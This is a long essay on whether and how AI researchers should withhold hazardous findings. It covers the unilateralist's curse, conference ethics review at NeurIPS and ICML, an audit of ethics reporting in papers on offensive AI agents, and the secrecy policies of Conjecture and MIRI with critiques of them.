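The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the highest of thirty estimates is usually further above the truth than the highest of three, even when both groups are equally careful. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the person who overestimates an item most tends to win it and overpay.

Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him. He reportedly expected them to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

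When people can reverse an action, the curse mostly leads them to waste effort undoing one another's work, but publication is harder to undo. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, suggested that votes on a forum could be an adequate check if a low score hid a harmful post in time. A commenter replied that this would not work for someone's home address, which readers can copy before the votes come in. The same is true of a training method that fits in one sentence, because the first readers can remember it even if moderators limit how many others see it.

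### When people make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely among researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. If all 30 holders always made the same judgment, the chance of publication would be 5%, the same as for one person. If they formed six independent groups, with everyone in a group judging alike, it would be about 26%. The curse is therefore weaker in a close community than the formula suggests.

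When a community like this is wrong, nearly everyone in it is wrong, so a vote among its members would approve the mistake. Davis distinguished such shared bias from the unilateralist's curse and called it a harder problem. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% follow one religion and take their opinion on some topic from its guru. The majority opinion is then the opinion of one person. The other 10% follow many different teachers but agree that the guru is wrong, and their agreement may be better evidence. By the same reasoning, a few reviewers from outside a research community may be more useful than many from inside it.

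### Discussing, correcting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They called this the principle of conformity and described several ways to follow it.

The holders could share their evidence and discuss it, but sometimes they do not know of each other, and sometimes discussion is unwise because the dispute is about whether to tell more people. They may also still disagree after a full discussion.

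An author who cannot talk to the others who have the same finding can still correct her own judgement. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her estimate of an item's value, because winning would suggest that she had overestimated it. Likewise, an author's decision matters only if nobody else publishes. She should therefore imagine that the others have all examined the finding and decided against publishing, and ask whether she would still think publication beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious she should be in a model where the true value of acting and the errors in estimating it each have a standard deviation of 1. With one other author, she should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 rather than zero, and with three others, only if it exceeds 1. They doubted that people could do such calculations in real cases.

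*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another forum post, examines what happens when everyone reasons this way. If each holder takes the others' silence as disapproval, everyone stays silent whatever they think. Silence then carries no information, and each holder has reason to trust her own judgement again. The solution is to leave part of the decision to chance. In the post's example, where 15 people each judge a finding correctly 75% of the time and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a person who favours publication should publish with a probability of only about 15%.

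The holders could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues noted that even a norm under which the tallest person decides would lift the curse, since tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. They preferred following existing laws and customs or taking a majority vote. Holders who cannot communicate could imagine such a vote and act on the result they expect. The table compares the methods for the 15 people in the forum post, assuming independent errors:

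| Who decides | A harmful finding gets out | A beneficial finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each person alone | 99% | Almost never |
| Each person alone, publishing 15% of the time when in favour | 43% | 18% |
| One person chosen in advance | 25% | 25% |
| A majority vote | 2% | 2% |
| Each person has a veto | Almost never | 99% |

Voting does far better than private caution, provided that the people who lose the vote accept the result.

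It is less clear who should vote. People who thought a line of research was dangerous may have stayed out of it and so have nothing to publish. A vote among those who hold the finding would exclude them and so lean towards publication. But outsiders cannot judge whether a secret finding should be published without learning it. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggested that the experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the finding.

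The choice of voters can also change the result in the other direction. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, but the public might have voted for release. An AI company that let only its own staff vote on disclosing a danger in its products would have the same problem.

### When the most worried person decides

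The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. If any one person can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides for everyone, and too many good actions are blocked. Bostrom and colleagues pointed to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Davis applied the point to censorship. If ten people read a harmless paper before publication, each with a 5% chance of thinking it dangerous, and one objection is enough to block it, they will block it 40% of the time. A commenter answered that pre-readers can take a vote.

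*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* opposes any general principle of conformity. Davis wrote the post because people sometimes cited the curse to justify censorship when he suspected they wanted to protect an interest group's power. The post lists people who did good by acting against prevailing opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and notes that loyalty, lost funding and prison already discourage dissent. It accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that people who want restraint should base their case on specific harms.

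Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that mavericks were behind much progress, but replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also thought that scholars used to be so deferential that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good by offsetting their deference, whereas modern science rewards originality. Neither side counted cases, so history does not settle the matter. But AI researchers win recognition by publishing first, and they face little pressure to stay silent that would offset the curse.

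In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the model but thought institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because it will go through many later safety tests. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories. His reasoning applies to the training method, because a reader with enough computing power could use it the same day without anyone testing it for danger.

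### Keeping what others consider dangerous

In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023), Thane Ruthenis asks researchers to keep a colleague's secret even if they doubt that it is dangerous. They may still discuss anything they already knew or later discover for themselves, so nobody can stop them from mentioning common knowledge by calling it an exfohazard. Under this rule, telling a researcher a secret doesn't make her more likely to spread it, so people can confide in her fairly safely.

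One reader feared that the rule would give strangers a veto. Ruthenis confirmed a narrower reading, in which only the view of the person who passed on the information counts. The reader accepted this version and restated it with a time limit, under which a researcher must keep quiet until she would have learned the information anyway. For example, if she would have found it herself in a week, she must keep quiet for a week.

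Such a rule can weaken the curse by limiting how many people decide whether to publish. Suppose three researchers independently discover the training method and each tells nine colleagues, so that 30 people know it. If all 30 decide for themselves, each with a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance of publication is 79%. Under Ruthenis's rule only the three discoverers decide, and the chance falls to 14%. The rule lowers the risk without giving anyone a veto over another person's discovery, but without a veto it cannot stop a discoverer who is wrong.

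It also depends on honesty about where an idea came from. Ruthenis admitted that a researcher who knows a secret might half-consciously steer her work towards the same idea. She would then believe that she had found it independently and was free to share it. An enforcer would have even more trouble than she would telling whether the discovery was independent.

### The 2024 appeal to stop publishing

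In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024), co-founder and head of research at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, went much further and asked researchers to discuss their ideas only in private with trusted colleagues. Leake regarded practically all ideas about AI as potential exfohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spreads. More people are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than to build a safe one, and they have more money and equipment, so Leake expected almost any insight to help the first group more. Because there was no established way to share ideas privately, Leake advised researchers to keep them to themselves for the time being.

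The appeal covers minor and familiar ideas too, because drawing attention to them could still do a little more damage. Leake also argued that each withheld idea helps even if other people go on publishing. This is consistent with the unilateralist's curse, which applies when several people hold the same finding and any one of them can undo the restraint of the rest. Leake's argument applies to people with different findings, who can each keep their own from the public, so the benefits of their restraint add up.

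Commenters objected that people cannot work out how to align AI without thinking and talking about AI, and that they think badly under heavy secrecy. One asked where the line would fall, and whether it would exclude research on generating music or on how monkeys see. Another thought Leake greatly overestimated the danger of ideas, because researchers meet far too many to try them all and ignore most that lack strong evidence. In this commenter's view, the valuable knowledge is which ideas work, and most forum posts do not contain it. A commenter who agreed still made an exception for a training improvement that its author has confirmed by experiment, a description that fits the hypothetical training method well.

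Private discussion also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses keeping new ideas about how AI might cause harm in private channels, because text on public websites ends up in AI training data. Researchers without ties to a major organisation would then have less access to the latest ideas and find it harder to do useful work on the risks.

### A binding rule or a duty to consult

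The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for authors not to decide alone whether to publish, but a weaker reason to punish those who do. Much of the benefit comes from combining several people's judgements, which authors can arrange voluntarily. A binding rule adds something only when an author hears the group's view, still disagrees and would otherwise publish. Such cases are important because the author who releases a harmful finding is likely to be the one most confident that it is safe. But some authors who confidently disagree with the group are right, and the rule would apply to them too.

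A forum or employer could also require an author to consult reviewers but leave the decision to her. She would have to show them her draft and wait, perhaps for a month, before deciding. This would help an author who had overlooked a danger, but it would not stop one who had considered the danger and dismissed it. Since their advice would not be binding, the reviewers could not block a good paper, so the reverse problem would largely disappear. However, each reviewer would be another person who knew the secret and could release it.

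How many people a rule covers matters as much as how strictly it is enforced. Suppose that 30 people hold a harmful finding and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If a perfectly enforced rule covers 20 of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the other ten will publish. Voluntary advice to all 30 would work about as well if it dissuaded two-thirds of those who would otherwise publish. If the rule covers only three people, as might happen when alignment researchers bind themselves and industrial laboratories find the same method, the chance of publication falls only from 79% to 75%.

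Those figures also assume that outsiders want what is best for the world and just make occasional mistakes. A company that expects to profit from publication may release the finding whatever its effects. A community's rule is more effective for findings that only its members are likely to make, and for artefacts that only they have, such as code and weights. For a method that many groups could discover, an effective rule would have to cover all of them, which would probably require law. Bostrom and colleagues warned that even national laws can recreate the curse among countries, because the country that takes the most favourable view of an action is the one most likely to permit it.

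## Requirements set by AI conferences, journals and preprint servers

Large AI conferences can influence many researchers whom an agreement among alignment researchers would not cover. Researchers from universities and companies compete to publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the field's leading conferences, and the organisers can refuse a paper that breaks their conditions.

### From a reviewer's flag to a decision

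Everyone who submits a paper to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) must complete a checklist on topics such as reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its main track handbook that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not a reason for rejection, and asks them to reward authors who are open about possible harm.

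NeurIPS asks reviewers about ethical concerns on its review form. A reviewer who is unsure can request an ethics review under any of eight headings, including safety and security, deception and harassment, and human rights. NeurIPS wants these requests only for concerns that would justify rejection if correct, and it tells reviewers not to lower the paper's score in the meantime.

Volunteers then carry out the ethics review. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to review up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July. The volunteers describe the risks and recommend changes, and the authors can reply. They cannot reject a paper, but their comments are considered by the ordinary reviewers and the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers. In extreme cases the programme chairs, who run the whole selection, can reject a paper on ethical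 grounds however good the science is. NeurIPS describes such rejections as rare, and in past cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

NeurIPS gives two examples of breaches too obvious to need an ethics review: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. In the second case, reviewers can ask the authors to add the discussion to the final version, or reject the paper and encourage them to submit it to another conference.

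At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), area chairs are the first to assess ethics flags. They can dismiss a concern, settle it with the authors and reviewers, or send the paper to two ethics reviewers (ICML, 2026). If the ethics reviewers find reasonable ways to reduce the harm, the area chair must make sure the authors adopt them. If they find an unfixable problem, an ethics chair writes a third review and the programme chairs decide.

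Other venues also check flags before acting on them. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which apply to conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, require reviewers to justify each flag. Ethics chairs then assess the flag before assigning a full review. The organisers had seen enough mistaken flags to publish a list of common ones, and warned that too many flags could delay valuable research. At FAccT (2026), a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of computer systems, the programme chairs examine each flagged paper and may appoint extra reviewers with relevant expertise.

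Ordinary reviewers can also turn a paper down over ethics. ICML (2026) gave its reviewers a six-point scale that lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the examples of what merits the lowest score, and NeurIPS uses similar wording. A paper that fails this way looks like any other rejected paper, so the number of formal rejections on ethical grounds understates how much the rules affect authors.

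### What a conference can make an author withhold

Most of these requirements are about what authors must disclose about risk. In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, discuss them and explain their decisions. Even a paper about weapons needs only "a thoughtful discussion of the risks". ICML used much the same wording in 2025.

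In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal, and prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. Authors who find a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards", for example by giving access only to users who accept a code of conduct. The safeguards rule comes close to a duty to withhold, but it applies to models rather than ideas.

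The NeurIPS code also expects every paper to include enough information for readers to reproduce its results, so an author who left out the step that makes her method dangerous might break one part of the code while following another. An ethics reviewer could recommend leaving the step out, and the programme chairs could reject the paper if she kept it in. She would still be free to publish the full version elsewhere.

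NeurIPS accepts papers that are already public as preprints, so a hazardous finding may be online before the conference reviews it. If a paper is rejected, its authors can also choose to make it public on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's reviewing. NeurIPS can investigate a breach of its code even after the conference, revoke a paper's status as a publication, and inform the author's employer and other conferences. These penalties could damage the author's career but would not remove the finding from the internet.

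Conference review also exposes an unpublished finding to more people. At ICML, four reviewers, an area chair and two ethics reviewers normally read a flagged paper that goes to full ethics review.

Both conferences forbid reviewers to share a submission or use its ideas before it becomes public. NeurIPS also keeps its reviewers' flags private, which avoids directing readers to the papers most useful for misuse. But this prevents outsiders from studying which papers were flagged or what happened to them.

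The cheaper training method from the hypothetical case would probably pass review at both conferences. None of the eight NeurIPS headings mentions faster progress in AI, and the method might look beneficial under the environmental heading because each training run would use less energy. ICML tells area chairs to dismiss a flag without further discussion if the contribution could apply equally to many other uses, and it accepts that authors need not fully address speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Its reviewers judge significance partly by whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning", so the speed-up would help the paper get accepted.

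### Preprint servers and journals

Preprint servers check papers much less thoroughly than conferences do, because they exist to make papers public quickly. Moderators at arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, check that a submission is scholarly and belongs in its subject category, but do not peer-review it. The biology server bioRxiv also screens for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, for material that might endanger patients or the public. Screeners at these two servers can look for something fairly specific, such as a modified pathogen or unsafe medical advice, whereas a dangerous result about training neural networks has no comparable outward sign.

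In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe arXiv and code-hosting sites such as GitHub as neutral channels that do not systematically govern how people use the material they host. They propose that repositories attach machine-readable restrictions to code, models and datasets, and require extra authorisation from anyone who wants to deploy them. Such restrictions would work better for a large model that stays on the repository's own servers than for a paper that anyone can download.

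Peer-reviewed journals usually judge a paper on scientific merit alone, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). Editors could still refuse a hazardous paper, and some life-science journals screen for biosecurity risks. The institute describes a paper whose authors claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Other researchers publicly pressed the publisher, Springer, to withdraw it. Critics objected to the quality of the science as well as the possible harm, so the case is weak evidence of how an editor would treat a sound but dangerous result. The campaign also drew press attention to the paper, which is a drawback of leaving objections to outsiders.

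### The broader impact statement of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS first required authors to write about the consequences of their work. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, each paper had to state its "potential broader impact" on society, positive and negative, and its authors had to disclose financial conflicts of interest. That year, the programme chairs rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

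*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey in which 59% of AI researchers supported pre-publication review of work with some chance of adverse impact. The 2020 rule required less than that, because authors assessed their own papers and most papers never went to an ethics reviewer.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which held two workshops on publication norms with the Partnership on AI in May 2020, recommended that all conferences and journals adopt similar requirements. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, introduced a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. But the institute warned that a statement could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. It wanted researchers to consider the consequences before starting a project, when they can still change the method, and suggested that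 they publish their expected results and impacts in advance. Researchers who first consider harm when they submit a paper have already done the work and have a strong incentive to publish it.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with the checklist. After several years of work on guidelines, NeurIPS (2023) announced its Code of Ethics, which it called an initial version, and used it to inform the checklist. Authors in 2026 no longer need a section on broader impacts. They must still consider possible harm and may discuss it anywhere in the paper, but discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit and may leave less room for results.

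The checklist asks specific questions, which an author may find harder to evade than a request for general reflection. But it covers many subjects besides harm to society, and an author can answer a question without much thought.

### What authors of papers on offensive AI agents report

Some of the most detailed evidence on ethics reporting comes from computer security. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines papers that present offensive AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks on computer systems. Researchers build these agents to test defences, but criminals could use them to attack other people's computers, so an author in this field can hardly overlook the possibility of misuse.

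Happe and Cito collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. They found 35 through a database of published research and another 19, mostly preprints, by following citations to two early papers. They excluded benchmarks and papers that only gave advice about attacks. Happe coded each paper on eleven aspects of ethics reporting and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

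| What authors reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 91% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 68% |
| Dual-use risk | 57% |
| A separate ethics section | 37% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 7% |

Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if the authors restricted access to their system, reported a security weakness to the company responsible, or gave defenders advice specific to language models. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 77% reported no concrete countermeasure, and 48% did not even offer general advice such as strengthening a system's ordinary defences.

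Authors who mentioned dual use were not more likely to keep their code or prompts private. Of the 27 papers whose authors released code or prompts, 70% mentioned dual use, compared with 44% of the other 27. Authors who release a tool may feel more need to discuss its risks. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better language models would make their systems easier to abuse, although anyone with the code could replace the old model with a newer one.

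The figures are based on what authors wrote, and some may have taken precautions without mentioning them. 43% of the papers contained no information about whether the code was available. Happe and Cito tried a very generous count, which treated every such omission as deliberate withholding and accepted general advice to defenders as a countermeasure. On that count, 70% of the papers had some countermeasure, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how one interprets the omissions.

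Peer review did not clearly improve how papers treated ethics. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the published papers, but their authors also released code or prompts more often (68% against 40%). The sample was small, and neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is also imperfect because authors may have revised some preprints for submission or written them with a conference in mind.

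Most of the papers predate the stricter rules that security conferences adopted for 2026. Happe and Cito compared six of these conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that neglect ethics. USENIX Security has the most detailed requirements. Authors must identify everyone affected, weigh benefits against harms, describe countermeasures or list the risks that remain, and explain their decision to go ahead. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two of instructions. Happe and Cito predict that authors will satisfy most of the new rules by documenting risks without reducing them. They would ask authors to state which concrete steps prevent harm and how much remaining harm the authors accept.

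### Whether conferences assess dual-use risk

In March 2026 Sahoo and colleagues claimed that major AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and FAccT, "do not systematically assess dual-use risks or impose conditions on publication", but they cited no evidence for this.

Every reviewer must answer questions about ethics, but at NeurIPS and ICML, someone with relevant expertise examines a paper for dual use only after a reviewer or area chair raises a concern. Most reviewers are there to judge the machine learning. Under NeurIPS rules, authors can lose their place at the conference by failing to discuss dual use, and reviewers can ask for that discussion in the final version. ICML area chairs must ensure that authors adopt reasonable mitigations. The conferences do not generally control how readers use a paper after it is published.

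Sahoo and colleagues mainly want to control that later use. They propose a form on which authors list foreseeable military applications and the uses they object to. The conference would publish these conditions with the paper, and researchers would come to regard work that violates them as unethical. The conditions would do little to restrain an army or a criminal, who does not need the approval of other AI researchers. Although Sahoo and colleagues criticize voluntary ethics, they do not ask conferences to suppress findings. They want institutions to have a veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication.

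They support the veto with a simple model of how responsibility disappears when many people share it. If *n* people are involved and each step of coordination succeeds with probability *α*, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*^(*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 13% with their default values of six people and 95%. They set the share to 100% for an institution with a veto. The model clearly expresses the worry that everyone can blame someone else, but it assumes that the veto works.

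### Reflection or standard phrases

Supporters of compulsory statements hope that writing about harm teaches authors to think about it. Happe and Cito found some support for this. Among papers that recognised dual use, 52% offered at least general advice to defenders, compared with 9% of those that did not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, careful authors may do both even when no statement is required.

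The opposite view is that authors learn which phrases satisfy reviewers. The two groups differed less on concrete countermeasures, at 23% against 4%, and that difference could be due to chance. Happe and Cito thought their results, like an earlier audit of NeurIPS impact statements by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, showed that a norm does not by itself make authors deal with harm. Sahoo and colleagues add that authors can record "due consideration" in writing instead of changing a decision. Authors who have described a risk may feel that they have dealt with it, and their reviewers may feel the same.

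Both effects could occur at once, in different authors or even in the same one. A student writing her first paper might learn something from a question that her supervisor has answered twenty times. An increase in the number of statements would not show which effects are occurring, because a conference that requires statements will receive them regardless.

A simple test would be to separate the statements from their papers and ask readers to match them up again. If readers did little better than chance, the statements would be too general to show much thought about the particular work. Accurate matching would show only that the statements were specific, so researchers would also need to check what authors did, such as whether they restricted access to code, warned the companies affected or dropped a risky experiment.

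Researchers could do this by repeating Happe and Cito's audit on papers written under the new security rules. If mentions of dual use rose well above 57% while code releases and concrete countermeasures stayed the same, the rules would mostly have added text to papers. The new audit would need to be larger, though. Suppose 30% of 54 new papers reported concrete countermeasures, twice the old rate. The difference would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

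A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer, and NeurIPS already runs such experiments on its reviewing. NeurIPS could ask a random half of authors to describe possible harms and their release plans when they register an abstract, and the other half only when they submit the finished paper. Assessors who did not know who was in which group could compare what each group released. This would test the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's argument for early reflection, although an abstract deadline comes late in most projects.

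Conferences could also publish more about their decisions. The institute recommended in 2020 that they keep a record of papers rejected for their risks, including the subfield and the authors' affiliations. If conferences published totals for each type of concern, researchers could see whether reviewers ever flag a paper for advancing capabilities, without any hazardous result being identified.

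## Secrecy as a condition of employment in AI organisations

Conference organisers see a paper only after its authors have finished it and decided to publish. An employer can step in much earlier, because it knows what its staff are working on, owns the computers that hold their code, and can dismiss anyone who reveals the work. AI companies rarely publish their secrecy rules in full. Conjecture, the alignment company that feared hastening AGI, did so in July 2022.

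### Secret, private and public projects

Staff at Conjecture had to mark every internal project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. A private project was open to a looser group, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation. Anyone could know about a public project, although staff still had to use discretion. Restricting whole projects rather than single ideas kept the number of secrets small, but Conjecture accepted that this would also hide some harmless material.

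At Conjecture, each secret or private project had an access document, which listed the people who knew about it and any details they could share more widely. The list could help someone looking for secrets, but Conjecture thought it needed one to coordinate its work. Staff were to pass on restricted information by talking rather than writing where possible. Ideally, people with no need to know would not learn how many secret projects existed or who worked on them.

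Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was its "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every restricted project. He helped choose each project's level at the start and settled disputes about who could join. Conjecture wanted whoever ran the company to know what it was working on and what it had chosen not to work on.

Any Conjecture employee could ask for a project to be made secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. New work that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret. To make a project public, every member had to consent, and they also had to consult trusted outsiders and win a strong majority. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and named the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it was considering.

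Because the members had to be unanimous, any one of them could block the release of a harmless project before an outsider had read any of it. The outside vote is a better safeguard against mistakes that colleagues share, since the voters don't depend on the company for their salaries. But the people on Conjecture's list came from the same small research community as its staff and could have made some of the same mistakes.

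Conjecture told staff who noticed a possible capability gain in a public project to consult the project leader or Leahy, who could move the risky experiments into a secret project. A researcher who found a cheaper training method while working on representations would probably have ended up with two projects, with the representations work still public and the training method in a restricted repository. If someone from another organisation mentioned a similar idea, she could ask how far they had got with it, but she could not tell them about her own.

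### How many people can keep a secret

Conjecture restricted information even among its staff because "trust does not scale". The risk of a leak follows the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, with leaks in place of mistaken decisions to publish. The middle column of the table gives Conjecture's results for 30 people, and the right-hand column applies the same formula to a five-person project.

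| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 30 succeed | All 5 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

Dividing the staff into small projects does not make a leak somewhere in the company less likely, because there are still 30 people who might talk. It limits what each of them can give away. Suppose that 30 people, each 95% reliable, work on six projects, and that anyone who leaks reveals everything she knows. If everyone knows all six secrets, an average of 4.7 will get out. If each person knows only the secret of her own five-member project, the average falls to 1.4. (This leaves out the coordinator, who knows all six.)

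Conjecture meant its secrecy rules to prevent accidental leaks and left espionage to a later policy. It warned staff that Google Docs keeps deleted text in a document's history, and it warned them not to brag to romantic partners. An employee might trust her own partner, but if everyone made that exception, everyone would have to trust 30 partners as well as their colleagues.

Conjecture admitted that secrecy would be a strain. Its employees were generally young and mostly immigrants, and much of their social life was talking to colleagues about projects. The company considered giving people on secret projects some open work too, or adding a confidant who knew only the outline of a project, but it guaranteed neither. It also wrote that it should by default avoid employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets.

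An employee who leaked a secret deliberately would lose her job, and Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate. He had to be open about the decision with everyone who knew the secret, and if he was the suspect, the next person in line would judge him. Staff who leaked by accident could expect leniency, particularly in the first few months, which gave them a reason to report mistakes quickly.

One reader complained that Conjecture had published a procedure rather than a standard. The policy gives five examples, all about training networks faster, but doesn't specify how dangerous a result must be to count as hazardous, so Leahy and the project leaders had to judge that case by case. Conjecture was clearer about what the policy excluded, such as "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards". If a manager tried to use the policy to hide an embarrassing result, an employee could at least point to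 that exclusion.

### MIRI's earlier policy, and what became of both

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, had adopted a simpler rule in 2018. In a research update that November, it announced that it would keep new results internal by default and publish them only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI worried that publishing could help others build more powerful systems. It also thought that researchers might avoid thinking of new ideas if they had to ask whether each one was safe to share.

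At both MIRI and Conjecture, researchers needed a reason to publish, whereas they would usually need a reason to withhold. MIRI's rule was meant to let its researchers think more freely. Conjecture's rules restricted its researchers more, since they could not discuss a secret project with most of their colleagues.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that its leaders had become much more pessimistic about the undisclosed research and were looking for other approaches. Early in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. The research was ambitious and might have failed even if MIRI had published it. But few outsiders saw it, so few could point out mistakes while it was under way or learn much from it afterwards.

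Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, because two parties can speak more freely when both know what they may pass on and to whom. But according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an essay on the company, Conjecture reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, though many people had been "verbally supportive".

### Millidge's case against routine secrecy

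Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, supported secrecy when he entered the alignment community and turned against most of it after seeing how it worked. In an essay from 2023 he argued that people should claim a finding is an infohazard only if they have strong empirical evidence for four things:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median NeurIPS paper.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
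3. The machine learning community does not already know about it.
4. It advances capabilities alone and has no implications for safety.

Millidge still accepted some secrecy. He wrote that someone who discovers a completely new way to make training 100 times faster should generally keep it to themselves.

Millidge's main complaint was that secrecy removes feedback. A researcher who calls her idea too dangerous to share appears both powerful and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is wrong without seeing it. If it is worthless, she loses nothing, because nobody finds out. Millidge compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset, and to a party of socialist intellectuals who all claim to have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to start one.

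People also overrate ideas they never test. Millidge had often heard about a "super infohazardous" idea and, when he was later told what it was, found that it had been in the literature for years with mixed results. The inventor had not searched the literature thoroughly because there seemed little point in researching an idea she did not intend to pursue. Even a careful search could have misled her, because researchers rarely publish failures. An obvious gap in the literature may exist because several doctoral students tried the idea and gave up.

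Conjecture's outside reviewers could have caught some of these mistakes, but Millidge doubted that a group of trusted insiders would be enough. He expected them to be overloaded with requests, and thought most of the important insights would come from people not yet established in the field. Einstein was working in a Swiss patent office when he began to transform physics. If physicists had circulated their work only among professors at a few elite universities, he could not have read it.

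Millidge was also concerned about how secrecy affects relationships at work, because staff with access to restricted projects gain status and those without it may conclude that their employer does not trust them. Conjecture had foreseen this problem and wrote in its policy that access was "by no means a sign of social status" and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Even with such a policy, employees can still notice whom the chief executive confides in.

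His most serious warning was about abuse. A leader can defend a decision by claiming reasons too dangerous to reveal, and subordinates cannot check the claim. Secrecy can also keep employees from comparing their experiences and noticing a pattern of bad behaviour, and a manager can threaten to dismiss whistleblowers for breaching secrecy. At Conjecture, Leahy knew every secret, ran the company and decided whether a leaker had acted deliberately. The company answered that he would be risking his reputation, but only people who knew the secret in question could see how he had decided.

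Millidge wrote that he had seen these failures himself, but he did not name an organisation. A commenter mentioned that Millidge had worked at Conjecture. His account of projects that staff could not discuss with colleagues fits Conjecture's policy, and he may well have had Conjecture in mind. But he was also writing about the wider alignment community, so his essay is not direct evidence of how Conjecture applied its rules. Another commenter, who was not an insider, had heard that people at Conjecture once thought of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step, and kept it secret until others published it. The best-known paper on the technique appeared in January 2022, so if the story is true, the decision to keep it secret probably came before the written policy.

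### Replies to Millidge

One critic shared Millidge's worry about feedback, adding that a person can be bad at recognising infohazards for a very long time without noticing. But the critic thought Millidge's second condition would miss the most dangerous ideas. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rocket engines would perform far worse than any aeroplane, and inventing rocket fuel would not make aeroplanes better. Similarly, a neuroscientist's partial theory of the brain might be a step towards a completely different kind of AI long before it improved any existing system.

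The critic would also have replaced the fourth condition with a question about timing. If capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the idea anyway before AI transforms society, an alignment researcher can wait for them and work on something else. She loses little by waiting if she has other useful work to do, and nothing if the idea turns out to be wrong.

The cheaper training method shows why the fourth condition matters. It halves the cost of training, so it probably meets the first. The researcher has tried it only on a test model, so she cannot yet claim that it works at scale. Even if she could, the method would help university groups study larger models, and on a strict reading of the fourth condition, any such benefit to safety means she should not call it an infohazard. Under the ratio test from the 2020 discussion, however, a small benefit to safety would not be enough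 to justify publication.

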